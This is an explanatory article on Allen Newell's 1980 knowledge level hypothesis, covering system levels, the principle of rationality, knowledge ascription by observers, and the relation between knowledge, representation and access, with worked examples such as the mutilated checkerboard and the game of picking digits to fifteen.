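# The knowledge level hypothesis: Newell's account of knowledge apart from symbols, and the problem of tacit knowledge

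## What is a system level, and why did Newell want another one?

The knowledge level hypothesis holds that what an intelligent system, whether a computer or a person, knows, wants and is able to do can explain and predict much of its behaviour, without any description of how it stores its knowledge. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), presented the idea at Stanford University on 19 August 1980, in the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Newell (1981), *The Knowledge Level*, appeared first as a university report and in *AI Magazine*, then in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982. Basden (2001), a retrospective with the same main title, counted 328 citations of Newell's paper by May 2001, more than for any of his other papers.

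People use the word "knowledge" for more than the facts they can recite. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but can seldom explain how. Knowledge that shows in what someone does, but that they do not or cannot state, is usually called tacit knowledge. The philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi had written about it well before 1980, and it is not obvious that Newell's account can include it.

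### Representation and knowledge around 1980

Most AI programs of the time worked from an explicit store of facts or rules, and researchers called the form of that store a representation. *Representation of Knowledge* (Barr and Davidson, 1980), a chapter for the *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a representation as data structures together with the procedures that interpret them, which lead a program to behave knowledgeably when it uses both. The procedures matter as much as the data because a list in a computer's memory, like an unread encyclopedia, does not produce knowledgeable behavior on its own.

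Their example is a program that stores the statements that robins are birds and that all birds have wings. Saying that the program knows these things means only that its data structures and procedures let it answer yes to "Are robins birds?" and "Do all birds have wings?" If someone asks whether robins have wings, the program has to infer the answer, because it isn't stored.

According to Brachman (1990), in *The Future of Knowledge Representation*, four kinds of representation predominated by 1980. The fact that robins have wings can illustrate all four. In a semantic network, a node for "robin" links to a node for "bird", which links to "wings". A frame is like a form. The frame for birds has a slot for wings, which the frame for robins inherits. Predicate logic uses a formula, "for every x, if x is a bird then x has wings". A production system contains the rule "if something is a bird,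 conclude that it has wings" and applies it whenever the condition holds. The data structures and procedures differ, but a competent programmer could get the same answer about robins from any of them, so it seems natural to say that all four programs know the same thing.

AI had no settled account of what knowledge was. Newell observed that his colleagues used "representation" clearly, almost as a technical term, but used "knowledge" informally, for "whatever it is that a representation has". Barr and Davidson wrote that there was no theory of knowledge representation, and that nobody could yet explain why some schemes suited certain tasks and not others.

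### Three signs of trouble

Newell thought the standard picture was serving the field reasonably well, but he pointed to three signs that something was wrong. Researchers treated representation as the seat of intelligence, they had drawn a bad lesson from a dispute about logic, and they agreed on almost nothing when surveyed about representation.

The mutilated checkerboard puzzle shows how representation came to seem magical. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut from a board of 64 squares, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so after 30 dominoes only two squares of the same colour remain. Squares of the same colour never share an edge, so the last domino can't cover them and the task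 is impossible. Thinking of the board as two numbers, 32 and 30, makes this quick to see, whereas searching through ways of laying dominoes would involve a hopeless number of cases.

In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, John McCarthy (1964) noted that the puzzle is easy to state in predicate logic but that the counting argument does not translate readily, and he conjectured that programs for finding proofs would struggle. Newell was more interested in what people concluded from the puzzle. Nobody had formulated the problem of *finding* the good representation in a way that a program could tackle, and many thought that finding one must take a new and different kind of intelligence. Newell compared this to believing in a homunculus, a little man inside the head who does the real thinking.

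Later work has measured the gap. Give every possible domino position a true-or-false variable, and require that exactly one domino cover each square. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that, with this encoding, any proof by resolution, a rule that combines two either-or statements into a third, must grow exponentially with the size of the board. On a 20-by-20 board, one leading solver produced a proof of over 65 million steps. The paper then allows proofs to introduce new variables that keep a running count, modulo 3, from one column to the next. The count starts at 2, every column preserves it, and the last column contradicts it. Proofs of this kind stay under a million steps up to boards of about 140 by 140, even though the puzzle is the same and only the proof's vocabulary has changed.

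Programs can now also make the switch themselves, at least here. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) gave an AI coding agent a set of checkerboard formulas and asked it to write a fast solver for them. One of the resulting solvers recognises the layout and replaces general search with counting constraints. It solved all five held-out formulas, while the baseline solved two. That solver wrote its proofs in a format that handles inequalities directly. The solvers that the agent wrote for two other proof formats solved three and one. The counting argument is famous, and language models were trained on the literature on such solvers, so the agent may have remembered the good representation rather than found it. Even so, a machine recast a puzzle about domino positions as a counting problem without needing a homunculus.

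Resolution was also central to the dispute over theorem proving. Alan Robinson published the method in 1965, in a form that handles statements about "all" and "some". To prove that robins have wings, given that robins are birds and birds have wings, a resolution program assumes that some robin has no wings and combines the statements until it derives a contradiction, that this robin both has wings and has none. The procedure is the same for any subject, and for a few years many researchers believed they had a general reasoning engine. Within about five years, according to Newell, it was clear that the engine could not prove theorems that people find hard or plan a robot's actions.

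The reaction had a slogan, "uniform procedures will not work", and it produced a new generation of programming languages for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert put the view in positive terms, arguing that intelligence rests on using large amounts of diverse knowledge in procedural ways rather than on a few general principles. But the reaction also left a feeling that logic itself was bad for AI, and this bothered Newell. That conclusion does not follow, because a slow proof procedure is a defect in a process, and logical formulas may still be a good way to state what someone knows. Brachman records that the field had largely returned to logic by 1990, and he lists Newell's proposal among the major contributions to that return.

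In 1978 Ronald Brachman, of the research firm BBN, and Brian Smith, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, decided to devote an issue of the newsletter of SIGART, a professional group for AI researchers, to knowledge representation. They found that they did not have a clear picture of the subject themselves, so they sent out a questionnaire. Smith (1978), in *How Is a Knowledge Representation System Like a Piano?*, warned that it might take an hour or two just to read. Question 27 distinguishes four things that one might represent (the world, a person's active thinking about the world, the language that person uses, and an abstract thing called knowledge about the world) and three things in a computer that might represent them (the data structures, the program that manipulates them, and the behaviour that results). Respondents had to say which pair they had in mind, which gave the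 phrase "the representation of knowledge" twelve possible meanings.

Brachman and Smith published the survey results in February 1980 as the 138-page *Special issue on knowledge representation*. There were about 80 replies, many on behalf of whole projects and typically about ten single-spaced pages long. Newell found no consensus in them on any substantive question, and no tidy set of underlying issues that could be used to map the disagreements. One respondent called standard practice in the area "the scandal of AI", and Brachman and Smith wrote of an "astounding range and variety of opinions". Bernard Meltzer evidently had the same survey in mind in *Knowledge And Experience In Artificial Intelligence*, his 1984 address to a European conference, when he described a questionnaire to the main American research groups that had found practically no common view on any aspect of the subject.

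The survey replies are good evidence that researchers disagreed, but weaker evidence that they shared no underlying idea. Newell conceded that the questions were often imprecise. Smith had said in advance that if no coherence emerged, the editors could conclude only that they had failed to find it, though he thought that outcome unlikely. Most groups, as Brachman later recalled, were also building systems that only they used, so they had little reason to agree on terms.

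Newell was betting that they did. He did not think the three signs amounted to a crisis, but he noticed that all three concerned representation and logic, and that knowledge hardly came up. So he asked what knowledge is, and proposed to find the answer in how AI researchers already used the concept when they built and discussed their programs. His precedent was the physical symbol system hypothesis, which he and Herbert Simon had put forward in 1976. It holds that a physical system able to store symbols, combine them into expressions and transform those expressions has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Newell said that this notion of a symbol had grown out of years of writing AI programs, not from a single discovery. His approach depended on AI's practice being sound. If it was fundamentally flawed, he remarked, that would be "just too bad for us".

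### The four parts of a level

Newell's answer depends on an idea that computer engineers of the time took for granted. The same machine can be described at several levels, each with its own subject matter. The device level describes electrons and magnetic domains, the circuit level describes currents and voltages, the logic level describes bits, and the program or symbol level describes symbols and the expressions they form. The configuration level is separate from this sequence, and a manager might use it to ask only how much data moves between processors and memories.

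Newell defined a system level by four parts. The *medium* is what the system processes, and the *components* are the basic units that process it. *Laws of composition* govern how components form a system, and *laws of behaviour* determine how the system's behaviour depends on its components and structure. He specified these parts for two neighbouring levels, the upper part of the logic level (the "register-transfer" level, which processes strings of bits) and the symbol level above it.

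| Part | Register-transfer level | Symbol level |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Strings of bits | Symbols and expressions |
| Components | Registers and functional units | Memories and operations |
| Laws of composition | Paths along which bits move | Designation and association, by which symbols refer and connect |
| Laws of behaviour | Logical operations | Sequential interpretation, one instruction after another |

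Suppose a register holds the bits 01100001 and an adding circuit adds one. The register now holds 01100010. This account is complete at the level of bits, and it predicts what the machine will do. At the symbol level, the same event might be the number 97 becoming 98, or the letter *a* becoming *b*. As Basden points out, 01100001 can encode either the number or the letter, and under a different character code the letter *a* is 10000001. So neither the bits nor the symbol can be worked out from the other alone.

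Newell made three general claims about levels, all of which apply to the knowledge level. First, each level has its own definition that refers to no other level, which is why programmers can work without knowing any circuit design. Second, each level is reducible to the one below, meaning that one can define its medium, components and laws in terms of systems at the lower level. For example, a suitable arrangement of registers and circuits is a machine that processes symbols. Third, neither definition is more fundamental, and both have to exist and agree. Basden takes "reduction" here to mean only implementation, which fits the example of the letter *a*.

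Newell's remaining claim, and the most important, is that levels are part of the physical world and not just a point of view. Anyone can abstract from the look of an object to its mass, because every object has a mass. But most electronic circuits can't be described in bits, because most ways of wiring up components yield voltages that do not behave as ones and zeros. Circuits with a logic-level description are therefore a special class, and those with a symbol-level description are a special class within it. Whether any physical system belongs to such a class is an empirical question, and a theorist who proposes a new level between two old ones may find that nobody can build a system that has it. This argument shows that level descriptions can fail to apply, but whether that is enough to make a level real, independently of any observer, has remained in dispute.

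Newell acknowledged that levels are approximations. A fault at a lower level can produce behaviour that makes no sense at a higher one, as when a program overruns its allotted memory and a variable takes on a wrong value that the program's instructions don't explain. He also admitted that the configuration level lacks a full set of laws and is closer to a pure abstraction than to a true level. Levels also describe only the system and not its surroundings, so a description in bits covers an aircraft's computer but not the aircraft.

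With those allowances, the familiar levels shared four features. A full specification of a system and its starting conditions determines what the system will do. The behaviour of the whole comes from each component acting locally on what reaches it. Variety comes from the many ways of assembling a few kinds of component. The medium is passive until a component changes it.

In this hierarchy, the symbol level covered both a program's knowledge and the way that knowledge was encoded. When researchers spoke of a program's "representation", they could mean either one, even though a semantic network and a set of rules can encode the same knowledge about robins in different data structures and procedures. Newell proposed keeping the encoding at the symbol level and making the knowledge the medium of a new level directly above it.

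## What does the knowledge level hypothesis claim?

Newell's hypothesis is that "there exists a distinct computer systems level, lying immediately above the symbol level", with "knowledge as the medium and the principle of rationality as the law of behavior". He called this a hypothesis because he thought that levels really exist, so whether there is another one is a scientific question. He allowed that his answer might be anything from "dead wrong to slightly askew".

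People describe one another this way all the time. In one of Newell's examples, someone waiting in a restaurant says it is odd that a friend hasn't arrived, because she knows where the place is and promised to come. In another, someone says a man is sure to fix something because he knows about cars. Without mentioning memory or brains, each speaker assumes that the person described has certain knowledge and a certain goal, and expects them to do whatever they know will help reach it. The hypothesis puts such descriptions in the same series as descriptions of circuits and programs.

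### The agent and its parts

The system at the knowledge level is an agent, which may be a person or a machine. It has a physical body, a body of knowledge and a set of goals. (The word "body" does two jobs here, which makes the original paper harder to follow than it need be.)

The physical body is whatever the agent acts with, such as a person's limbs or a robot's wheels. Newell treated it, for simplicity, as a set of actions. The body can be very complicated, but the knowledge-level description includes only the agent's power to start an action. For a cyclist, "ride to the station" might be a single action. The small movements that keep the bicycle upright would then belong to the body, and the description would leave them out. Newell gave no rule for how finely to divide actions, and for skills like cycling, that choice determines how much of the skill the description includes.

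The body of knowledge resembles a memory in that the agent keeps whatever it learns and can add more through its actions. But the description leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know about a memory, such as how the agent stores an item and how long it takes to find one. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) explains how strong this idealisation is. Knowledge that an agent acquires while pursuing one goal is available for every later goal, and there is no limit on how much it can know or how much of that knowledge it can use in choosing an action.

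No real system is like that, and Rosenbloom and colleagues defined a system's intelligence as how close it comes to being a knowledge-level system. Perfect intelligence would therefore require having no internal limits. They kept this separate from generality, which is the range of goals a system can have, the knowledge it can acquire and the ways it can interact with its surroundings. A program that applied everything it knew about noughts and crosses would count as very intelligent but hardly general. Many people would find that an odd use of "intelligent", and the three researchers acknowledged that their definition was open to dispute.

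A goal is also a piece of knowledge, about a state of affairs in the agent's environment. Many people know what a tidy kitchen looks like, but a tidy kitchen is a goal only for someone trying to bring it about. Newell kept goals separate from the agent's other knowledge so that they could play this different role. Relations between goals are part of that other knowledge and need no structure of their own. For example, someone who wants coins to pay a tram fare knows how the two goals are linked.

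### The principle of rationality

The principle of rationality is the law that connects these parts. In Newell's wording, an agent with "knowledge that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals" will "select that action".

Suppose a woman wants to be at work by nine. She knows that a taxi, a bus or a tram will get her there in time, and that walking will not. The principle applies equally to the taxi, the bus and the tram, but it does not specify what happens when several actions would reach the goal. So Newell added an auxiliary principle, the *equipotence of acceptable actions*, under which an agent selects every action that it knows will lead to the goal. This principle does not favour the best way of reaching a goal over any other, so the taxi has no advantage even if it would arrive ten minutes before the bus.

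"Select" is a technical term here, meaning to put an action in a set of candidates. If all the principles together leave only one candidate, an observer can predict what the agent will do. If they leave several, the observer can predict only that the agent will do one of them.

Now suppose that the woman also wants to spend less than five pounds. The bus, the tram and walking all satisfy this second goal. Another auxiliary principle, the *preference for joint goal satisfaction*, covers the case of two goals. The agent keeps only the actions that appear in both sets:

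{*a*, *b*, *c*} ∩ {*b*, *c*, *d*} = {*b*, *c*}

Suppose she also likes to avoid effort, and the tram stops at her door while the bus stop is at the top of a hill. Avoiding effort is a goal like the others, and it rules out the bus. Only *c* remains, so the observer can predict that she will take the tram. Newell expected general goals, such as saving effort or money, to settle many choices that the task leaves open.

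But suppose instead that her second goal is to spend nothing at all. Only walking achieves that, and walking will make her late:

{*a*, *b*, *c*} ∩ {*d*} = ∅

No action serves both goals, so the principle does not select an action. She will still do something, but an observer who knows only her goals and knowledge cannot predict what it will be.

The principle also depends on what the agent knows, not on what is true. If the tram drivers are on strike, the woman stops selecting the tram only if she has heard about it. Otherwise, the observer should expect to see her waiting at the stop. Newell wrote that physical limits restrict which actions can happen, but affect which ones the agent selects only if the agent knows about them.

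The principle can be extended. The woman might prefer being punctual to saving money, without any further goal to explain the preference. She might also know that the tram is late one day in ten. She could then weigh each outcome by its probability, or choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Newell pointed out that game theory and decision theory had already explored these extensions. He thought that none of them would yield a principle that settles every choice.

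An economist might reply that a utility function would settle the agent's choice. It gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Newell answered in a footnote that such schemes work by crediting the agent with a complete set of preferences that directly fixes its choice in every possible situation, and so they give up on explaining actions by goals together with knowledge of the task. Once a table lists what the woman does on every kind of morning, her knowledge of where the tram goes is no longer needed to explain her choice. This criticism is fair against a table of choices, but less so against ordinary decision theory, which separates an agent's beliefs about the results of its actions from the values it puts on outcomes, and needs both to reach a decision. The better objection is that few people have such a complete set of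 preferences for an observer to discover.

Newell later put the law more simply, in a passage from his 1990 book that Laird and Rosenbloom quote in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). It says that a system that wants goal G, and knows that act A will bring G about, will do A. This version is easier to remember, but "do" is a worse word than "select". Taken literally, it implies that the woman will take the taxi, the bus and the tram to work on the same morning, because she knows that each would get her there.

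### Knowledge as whatever makes the principle work

Newell defined knowledge, the medium of the new level, as "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" in such a way that its behaviour "can be computed according to the principle of rationality". Ascribing knowledge to an agent means attributing it to the agent to explain or predict what the agent does.

Newell admitted that this might look like a "reverse, even perverse" way to define knowledge. One would normally expect to find out what someone knows first, and then use it to explain what they do. Under his definition, an observer instead infers what someone knows from their actions and goals. Suppose the woman walks past the tram stop one morning and gets on a bus. If her goals are the same as usual, the observer can infer that her knowledge has changed, and may conclude that she has heard about the strike. The definition concerns only what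 knowledge does, not what it is made of or where it is kept.

Newell defended the definition by pointing to how AI researchers already talked. They might say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. Newell took them to mean that no amount of work by the program's present processes, on its present data, would produce the move that avoids the draw. They might also say that a table in a program's memory "holds" certain knowledge before anyone has written a process to use the table. Here he took them to mean that such a process could exist, even if it turned out to be too slow to be useful. In both cases, knowledge is a potential for action, which Newell compared with what the linguist Noam Chomsky called competence.

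One worry is that the definition makes the principle of rationality impossible to refute. If the woman takes a taxi after saying that she wanted to save money, the observer can decide that she didn't want to save money, or that she didn't know about the tram. Because the observer can change both the goals and the knowledge attributed to her, some combination will fit almost anything she does.

Newell did not raise the worry in this form, but his account contains part of an answer. Most of what an agent knows is about its environment, which the observer can see too. Goals are hidden, but they are fairly stable, and the observer can infer them from past behaviour or, with human adults, often ask. So the knowledge and goals that the observer ascribes to explain one action must also fit later actions. This gives the principle some content, provided that the observer does not keep adjusting the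 ascription to fit each new action. The definition needs this condition but does not include it.

### The observer and the agent

Newell drew a diagram of the situation in which people use the concept of knowledge. It shows an agent and an observer who is trying to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the agent is the woman on her way to work and the observer is her neighbour.

1. The neighbour ascribes to her some knowledge, K, about trams, times and fares, and some goals, G. He can see for himself what her surroundings are like and what she is able to do.
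2. He applies the principle of rationality to K and G, and predicts that she will take the tram. Assume that he is right, and that she behaves as if she had K and G.
3. What the woman actually has inside her is a symbol system, S, made up of data structures and processes. It lets her work out the actions that someone with K and G would take.
4. The neighbour has knowledge of his own, K′. It includes K and G, along with the knowledge that these belong to her.
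5. What the neighbour actually has inside him is another symbol system, S′. It lets him calculate what she would do if she had K and G.

The story contains two symbol systems, and neither is K. They need not resemble each other, since the woman might remember a map of the tram lines while her neighbour remembers a list of stops. The two manage, as Newell put it, "without there being any physical structure that is the knowledge". Newell did not equate S with the knowledge because he held that no finite structure could contain everything an agent might act on.

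The observer must also be an agent, because in Newell's theory only agents can have or ascribe knowledge. Newell ascribes K′ to the neighbour when he draws the diagram, so in neither case does anyone find knowledge by looking inside an agent.

Newell thought that the neighbour needs hardly any theory of the woman's mind to predict what she will do. The neighbour pretends that her goals are his own, considers the same streets and timetables, and works out what he would do. He then treats the result as a prediction instead of acting on it. His own symbol system does all the processing, so the method amounts to simulating the other agent. Newell noted that this isn't trivial for people. He cited Jean Piaget's early work on egocentrism in children, and the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who usually gets the credit for the phrase "taking the role of the other".

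A weakness of this method is that the neighbour, who gets most of K by looking at the world, will tend to assume the woman knows whatever is true. If he has heard about the strike and she hasn't, he will wrongly predict that she will take the bus, unless he also keeps track of what she has had a chance to learn.

### How the knowledge level departs from the levels below it

The knowledge level lacks all four features that the familiar computer levels share. Newell called these differences surprises and said they stretched the notion of a system level without breaking it.

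At the knowledge level, an agent always has the same parts, and all of them bear directly on its choice of action. An engineer can wire the same few kinds of circuit into a calculator or a clock, but the knowledge level has no laws of composition and no way to build a complicated agent out of simpler ones. A chess master and a car mechanic have the same structure at this level and differ only in what they know, what they want and what they can do. Newell deliberately defined the structure so that nobody would need to know anything about it to predict what the agent does.

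In a circuit, each component reacts to the signals that reach it, and the behaviour of the whole is the sum of these local events. The knowledge level's law of behaviour, the principle of rationality, instead relates knowledge and goals directly to actions, without mentioning a mechanism. Newell pointed out that physics has laws like this too. According to Fermat's principle, light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. Light doesn't compare routes, and a physicist can derive the same path from the way waves spread from place to place. A global law and a local mechanism can therefore both be true of the same event. Newell noted that the comparison is imperfect, because physical principles of this kind usually pick out a minimum or maximum and the principle of rationality doesn't.

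**Determinacy.** Unlike a complete description of a program, its data and its inputs, a complete description of an agent's knowledge and goals may not determine what the agent will do next, as with the woman who wants to be punctual and spend nothing. Newell called the knowledge level *radically incomplete*, meaning that it cannot explain whole ranges of behaviour, which can be described only at the symbol level. He thought that anyone using the knowledge level had to accept this.

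The medium at the knowledge level is knowledge, which is unlike a string of bits. You can write a string of bits on a blackboard or point to the memory cells that contain it, and it stays the same until some component changes it. But a program that has to infer that robins have wings knows this without storing it, so there is no entry to point to.

Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, think "medium" was an unfortunate word because it suggests a material like clay or paint. They take the medium to be what an agent's representations mean, not how the agent encodes them. If someone knows the answer to a question, we can predict that they can answer it. How long they take depends on how they have stored the answer, which belongs to the level below.

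These departures may not be as harmless as Newell thought. The lack of determinacy is the hardest to accept, partly because he had hesitated to call the configuration level a true system level when it lacked a full set of laws. The knowledge level has one main law, which often leaves the agent's behaviour open even with its extensions, so it is hard to see why the same reasoning should not apply to it. Basden, who is otherwise an admirer, also complains that a radically incomplete level can no longer do everything a level is supposed to do.

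On the other hand, Newell's main reason for thinking that levels are real does seem to carry over to the knowledge level. His reason was that each level applies only to a special class of systems. Laird and Rosenbloom observed in 1992 that many systems, including most computer systems of the time, cannot be described at the knowledge level because they don't fully use the knowledge available to them. If they were right, an observer who ascribes knowledge and goals to such a system will get its behaviour wrong, so a knowledge-level description can fail.

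### What Newell left to philosophers and took from Simon

In a traditional philosophical account, knowledge is justified true belief. On that account, the woman waiting for a tram during the strike does not know that it will take her to work, because her belief is false. Newell counts the belief as knowledge because it makes her behaviour predictable, whether she relied on a printed timetable or a guess. He said that AI treats all knowledge as fallible and calls it knowledge anyway, so that to a philosopher the field deals only in beliefs. He conceded that his theory was "simply inattentive" to philosophy's concern with certainty.

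Newell's definition doesn't require knowledge to be true. This is reasonable for a theory of behaviour, because people act on false beliefs just as they act on true ones, but it creates a problem for describing expertise. A doctor who acts confidently on a mistaken theory has knowledge in Newell's sense, just as a doctor with the right theory does. To call one of them the expert, an observer needs a standard of success that the definition doesn't provide.

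Among philosophers, Newell felt closest to Daniel Dennett, who also predicted behaviour by assuming rationality but held that the levels depend on the observer. Newell's approach also resembles that of Karl Popper, who used a "rationality principle" to explain social events. Young and West find Newell's principle apparently identical to Popper's and think he was probably referring to it, although they could find no place where he cited it. The shared name is weak evidence that he was. Newell did acknowledge the influence of game theory, decision theory and, above all, his colleague Herbert Simon.

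Simon's idea was that a system that adapts to its surroundings hides its internal structure. After the woman has travelled to work in the same city for ten years, her route reflects the tram lines, the timetable and where her office is. Someone who followed her for a week would learn a lot about the city but very little about how her memory works. Newell traced this idea back to Simon's work in the 1940s on "economic man", who chooses the best of all possible options, and "administrative man", who knows less and settles for something good enough. Newell and Simon's 1972 book, *Human Problem Solving*, had a chapter on the task environment based on the same point.

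Newell described the knowledge level as a refinement of this view, not a new theory. He gave it a place among the computer levels, with knowledge as its medium and its own law of behaviour. The resulting agent is an odd mixture of Simon's two characters. Like administrative man, it accepts any action that reaches its goal, but it never runs out of time to think or overlooks a consequence of what it knows. In Newell's scheme, the limits on human thinking that Simon studied belong to the symbol level.

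## How can knowledge be separated from the symbols that carry it?

Newell thought that knowledge of the world "cannot be captured in a finite structure", so he rejected the simpler view that the symbol system inside the woman on her way to work *is* her knowledge.

### The chess position

Newell's example is a chess position. A player who wants to win might act on whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, or whether it still could if the bishop moved or the rook were lost. Each answer is a truth about the position that could change what the player does, so a structure that was itself the player's knowledge would have to contain all such truths, and Newell thought the list was endless.

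Newell himself raised the obvious objection that the player and the position are both finite, so it is hard to see where anything unlimited could come from. He replied that the observer would have to state the limit. Someone with a detailed model of the player's thinking might be able to say which questions the player would reach. But a knowledge-level description leaves the thinking out, so the observer can rely only on his own study of the position, and he can't tell in advance how much he will find.

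On this account, the player has a finite structure and a process that keeps getting more knowledge out of it. Newell pictured the knowledge itself as a giant table in which each entry links a state of the world and a goal to an action that achieves the goal. He said the table would have to be infinite, so no agent could store it. Instead, an intelligent agent produces entries as its task requires them.

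This reply establishes less than Newell wanted, because a limit can exist even if no one can state it. Chess has finitely many positions, each with finitely many legal moves, so a table of the best move for every position would be finite, though much too long to write out. The table for noughts and crosses is small. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and any computer can store a good move for each. Newell allowed in a footnote that agents with finite knowledge were possible, but he thought they would be "extraordinarily limited". Arithmetic would have been a better example for him, since there is no end to the sums that a person who can add can do, if we ignore tiredness and death.

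The hypothesis doesn't depend on the knowledge being infinite, so it applies to the most limited agent as well as to the chess player. Suppose one program looks up its moves at noughts and crosses in the full table, and another works them out from the rules. If they always make the same moves, an observer has the same grounds for ascribing knowledge to both. The knowledge can't be the table, because the second program has no table. Even in the first program, the table alone isn't the knowledge, because a process that mistook noughts for crosses would use the same entries to play very differently.

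### From one level to the other

To show how the knowledge level reduces to the symbol level, Newell matched the two part by part.

| Knowledge level | Symbol level |
|---|---|
| Agent | The total symbol system |
| Actions | Symbol systems with transducers |
| Knowledge | Symbol structures plus their processes |
| Goals | Knowledge of the goals |
| Principle of rationality | The total problem-solving process |

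A transducer, such as a camera or motor controller, converts between symbols and physical signals. Any amount of programming can surround it, so a single action at the knowledge level, such as riding to the station, may be a large program at the symbol level.

Goals don't need a separate mechanism. The woman's goal of reaching work by nine becomes a description of that outcome, a record that she wants it, and perhaps some notes on methods and earlier attempts. Newell thought it hardly mattered whether the notes were part of the goal or of her general knowledge.

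The last row hides the most detail. At the knowledge level, one principle applies uniformly to everything the agent knows. A symbol system can't produce everything it has encoded at once, so it has to search for whatever is relevant to its goals, and the ways of organising that search vary as much as AI programs do. Newell compared the knowledge level to a baby's skin, which looks smooth to the eye but is intricate under a microscope. An engineer who opened up an intelligent machine should therefore not expect to find a component for each row of the table.

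Programmers also describe parts of a program as if they knew things. Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, had modules called "knowledge sources", each dealing with one subject, such as syntax. Saying that a module knows syntax treats it as a small agent, which risks bringing back the homunculus. Newell thought this was safe as long as the builders eventually replaced every such description with data structures and processes. Even a very simple module can fit the description of an agent fairly well, because the designer also controls its goals and its surroundings.

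### Representation = Knowledge + Access

Newell summarized the relation between the knowledge level and the symbol level as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". Access means the processes that apply encoded knowledge to an action, together with the time and effort they take. Every representation makes some of its knowledge quicker and easier to use than the rest.

In one game, two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9. Each digit can be picked only once, and the first player to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Ann has 2 and 8, Ben has 5, and it is Ben's turn. If he takes 4, he could win with 6 on his next turn, but Ann can force a win by taking the 6 herself. She would then hold 2, 6 and 8 and could win with either 7 (2 + 6 + 7) or 1 (6 + 8 + 1), and Ben could block only one of them.

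Most people find that hard to see in advance. It becomes much easier if the players write the digits in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. These eight lines are the only sets of three different digits that do, so the game is noughts and crosses. Ann has two opposite corners and Ben has the centre. If Ben takes a third corner, Ann takes the fourth and can then win on either of two lines. Anyone who has played much noughts and crosses knows that Ben should take a side square, which is any remaining odd digit.

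In Newell's sense the two forms of the game carry the same knowledge, since every threat and every good move follows from the rules of either. But the knowledge is easier for a person to use in one form than in the other. To spot a threat among the digits, a player has to add two of them, subtract the total from 15 and check whether the answer is still available. With the square, the player only has to look. This advantage depends on human vision. A program might store the square as nine memory cells and a list of eight lines, and do the arithmetic just as quickly as it checks the lines. How easy the knowledge is to use therefore depends on both the structure that holds it and the process that reads it.

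The game also poses a small problem for Newell. Someone who keeps losing with the digits will probably play better as soon as they see the square. Yet the square follows from arithmetic they already knew, and the knowledge level treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it knows. A description at that level would therefore leave out what they gained by seeing the square.

The work needed to access knowledge can differ even when the notation stays the same. Moore's *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982) describes a program that stores which block rests on which and needs a rule for "above". One rule makes X above Y if X is on Y, or if X is on something that is above Y. Another makes X above Y if X is on Y, or if X is above something that is on Y. For any finite pile of blocks, the two rules give the same answer for every pair. But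 under standard methods of deduction, the first works upwards from the lower block, so it suits listing everything above a given block. The second works downwards from the upper block, so it suits listing everything below one. A third version, in which X is above something that is above Y, is equally correct but hard to control for either purpose.

### Logic as a tool and as a candidate

An observer needs a language to state exactly what a representation contains. Knowledge is about the agent's surroundings, and Newell regarded logics as a refined means of describing them. The observer writes down some statements, and the agent's knowledge is whatever follows from them. Newell thought any exact analysis of knowledge had to be logical, and he compared talk of a non-logical analysis to the sales talk about "programmerless programming".

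Logic is also one of the forms in which an agent might store what it knows, but Newell gave it no special standing in that role. An agent can store knowledge just as well in pictures, remembered scenes or English sentences if it has the processes to use them. Scientists can't use pictures or English as tools of analysis, because nobody has managed to write those processes down, whereas the rules of a logic are fully explicit. But reasoning in logic can be slow, and contradictions are a serious problem, because any statement follows from a contradiction and no finite amount of checking is guaranteed to reveal one. So Newell praised Nils Nilsson's 1980 AI textbook for using predicate logic to discuss every kind of representation, but thought the book was wrong to introduce logic together with resolution, a proof method, as though logic were mainly for solving problems.

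Newell publicly put it to John McCarthy that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge, not for reasoning by intelligent agents. By Newell's account, McCarthy "denied it flat out". The conference paper *Knowledge Representation* (Bobrow, Hendrix and colleagues, 1977) describes a panel on representation that included both men.

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) treated the use of logic in research as a separate issue from whether logical sentences make good data structures. Sentences are easy to communicate and mean something in many contexts, but they are slow to act on and take up space. McCarthy therefore expected a large system to keep some information as sentences, some as compiled programs, and some in both forms. For example, a ball player's habit of watching the ball is built into his "program", but he also has it as a sentence so that he can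 pass the advice on.

McCarthy also had a test that comes close to separating knowledge from access. In it, a robot turns whatever it senses into sentences, adds only sentences that follow logically from those it has, and acts when it derives "I should emit output X now". If no program could reach the goal in this way, however fast it ran, the robot's theory of the world is *epistemologically* inadequate. If the theory is good enough but no program could use its facts at a reasonable speed, in any representation, the theory is *heuristically* inadequate. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes drew this distinction in 1969, and Newell accepted that they might see his theory as at most a refinement of it.

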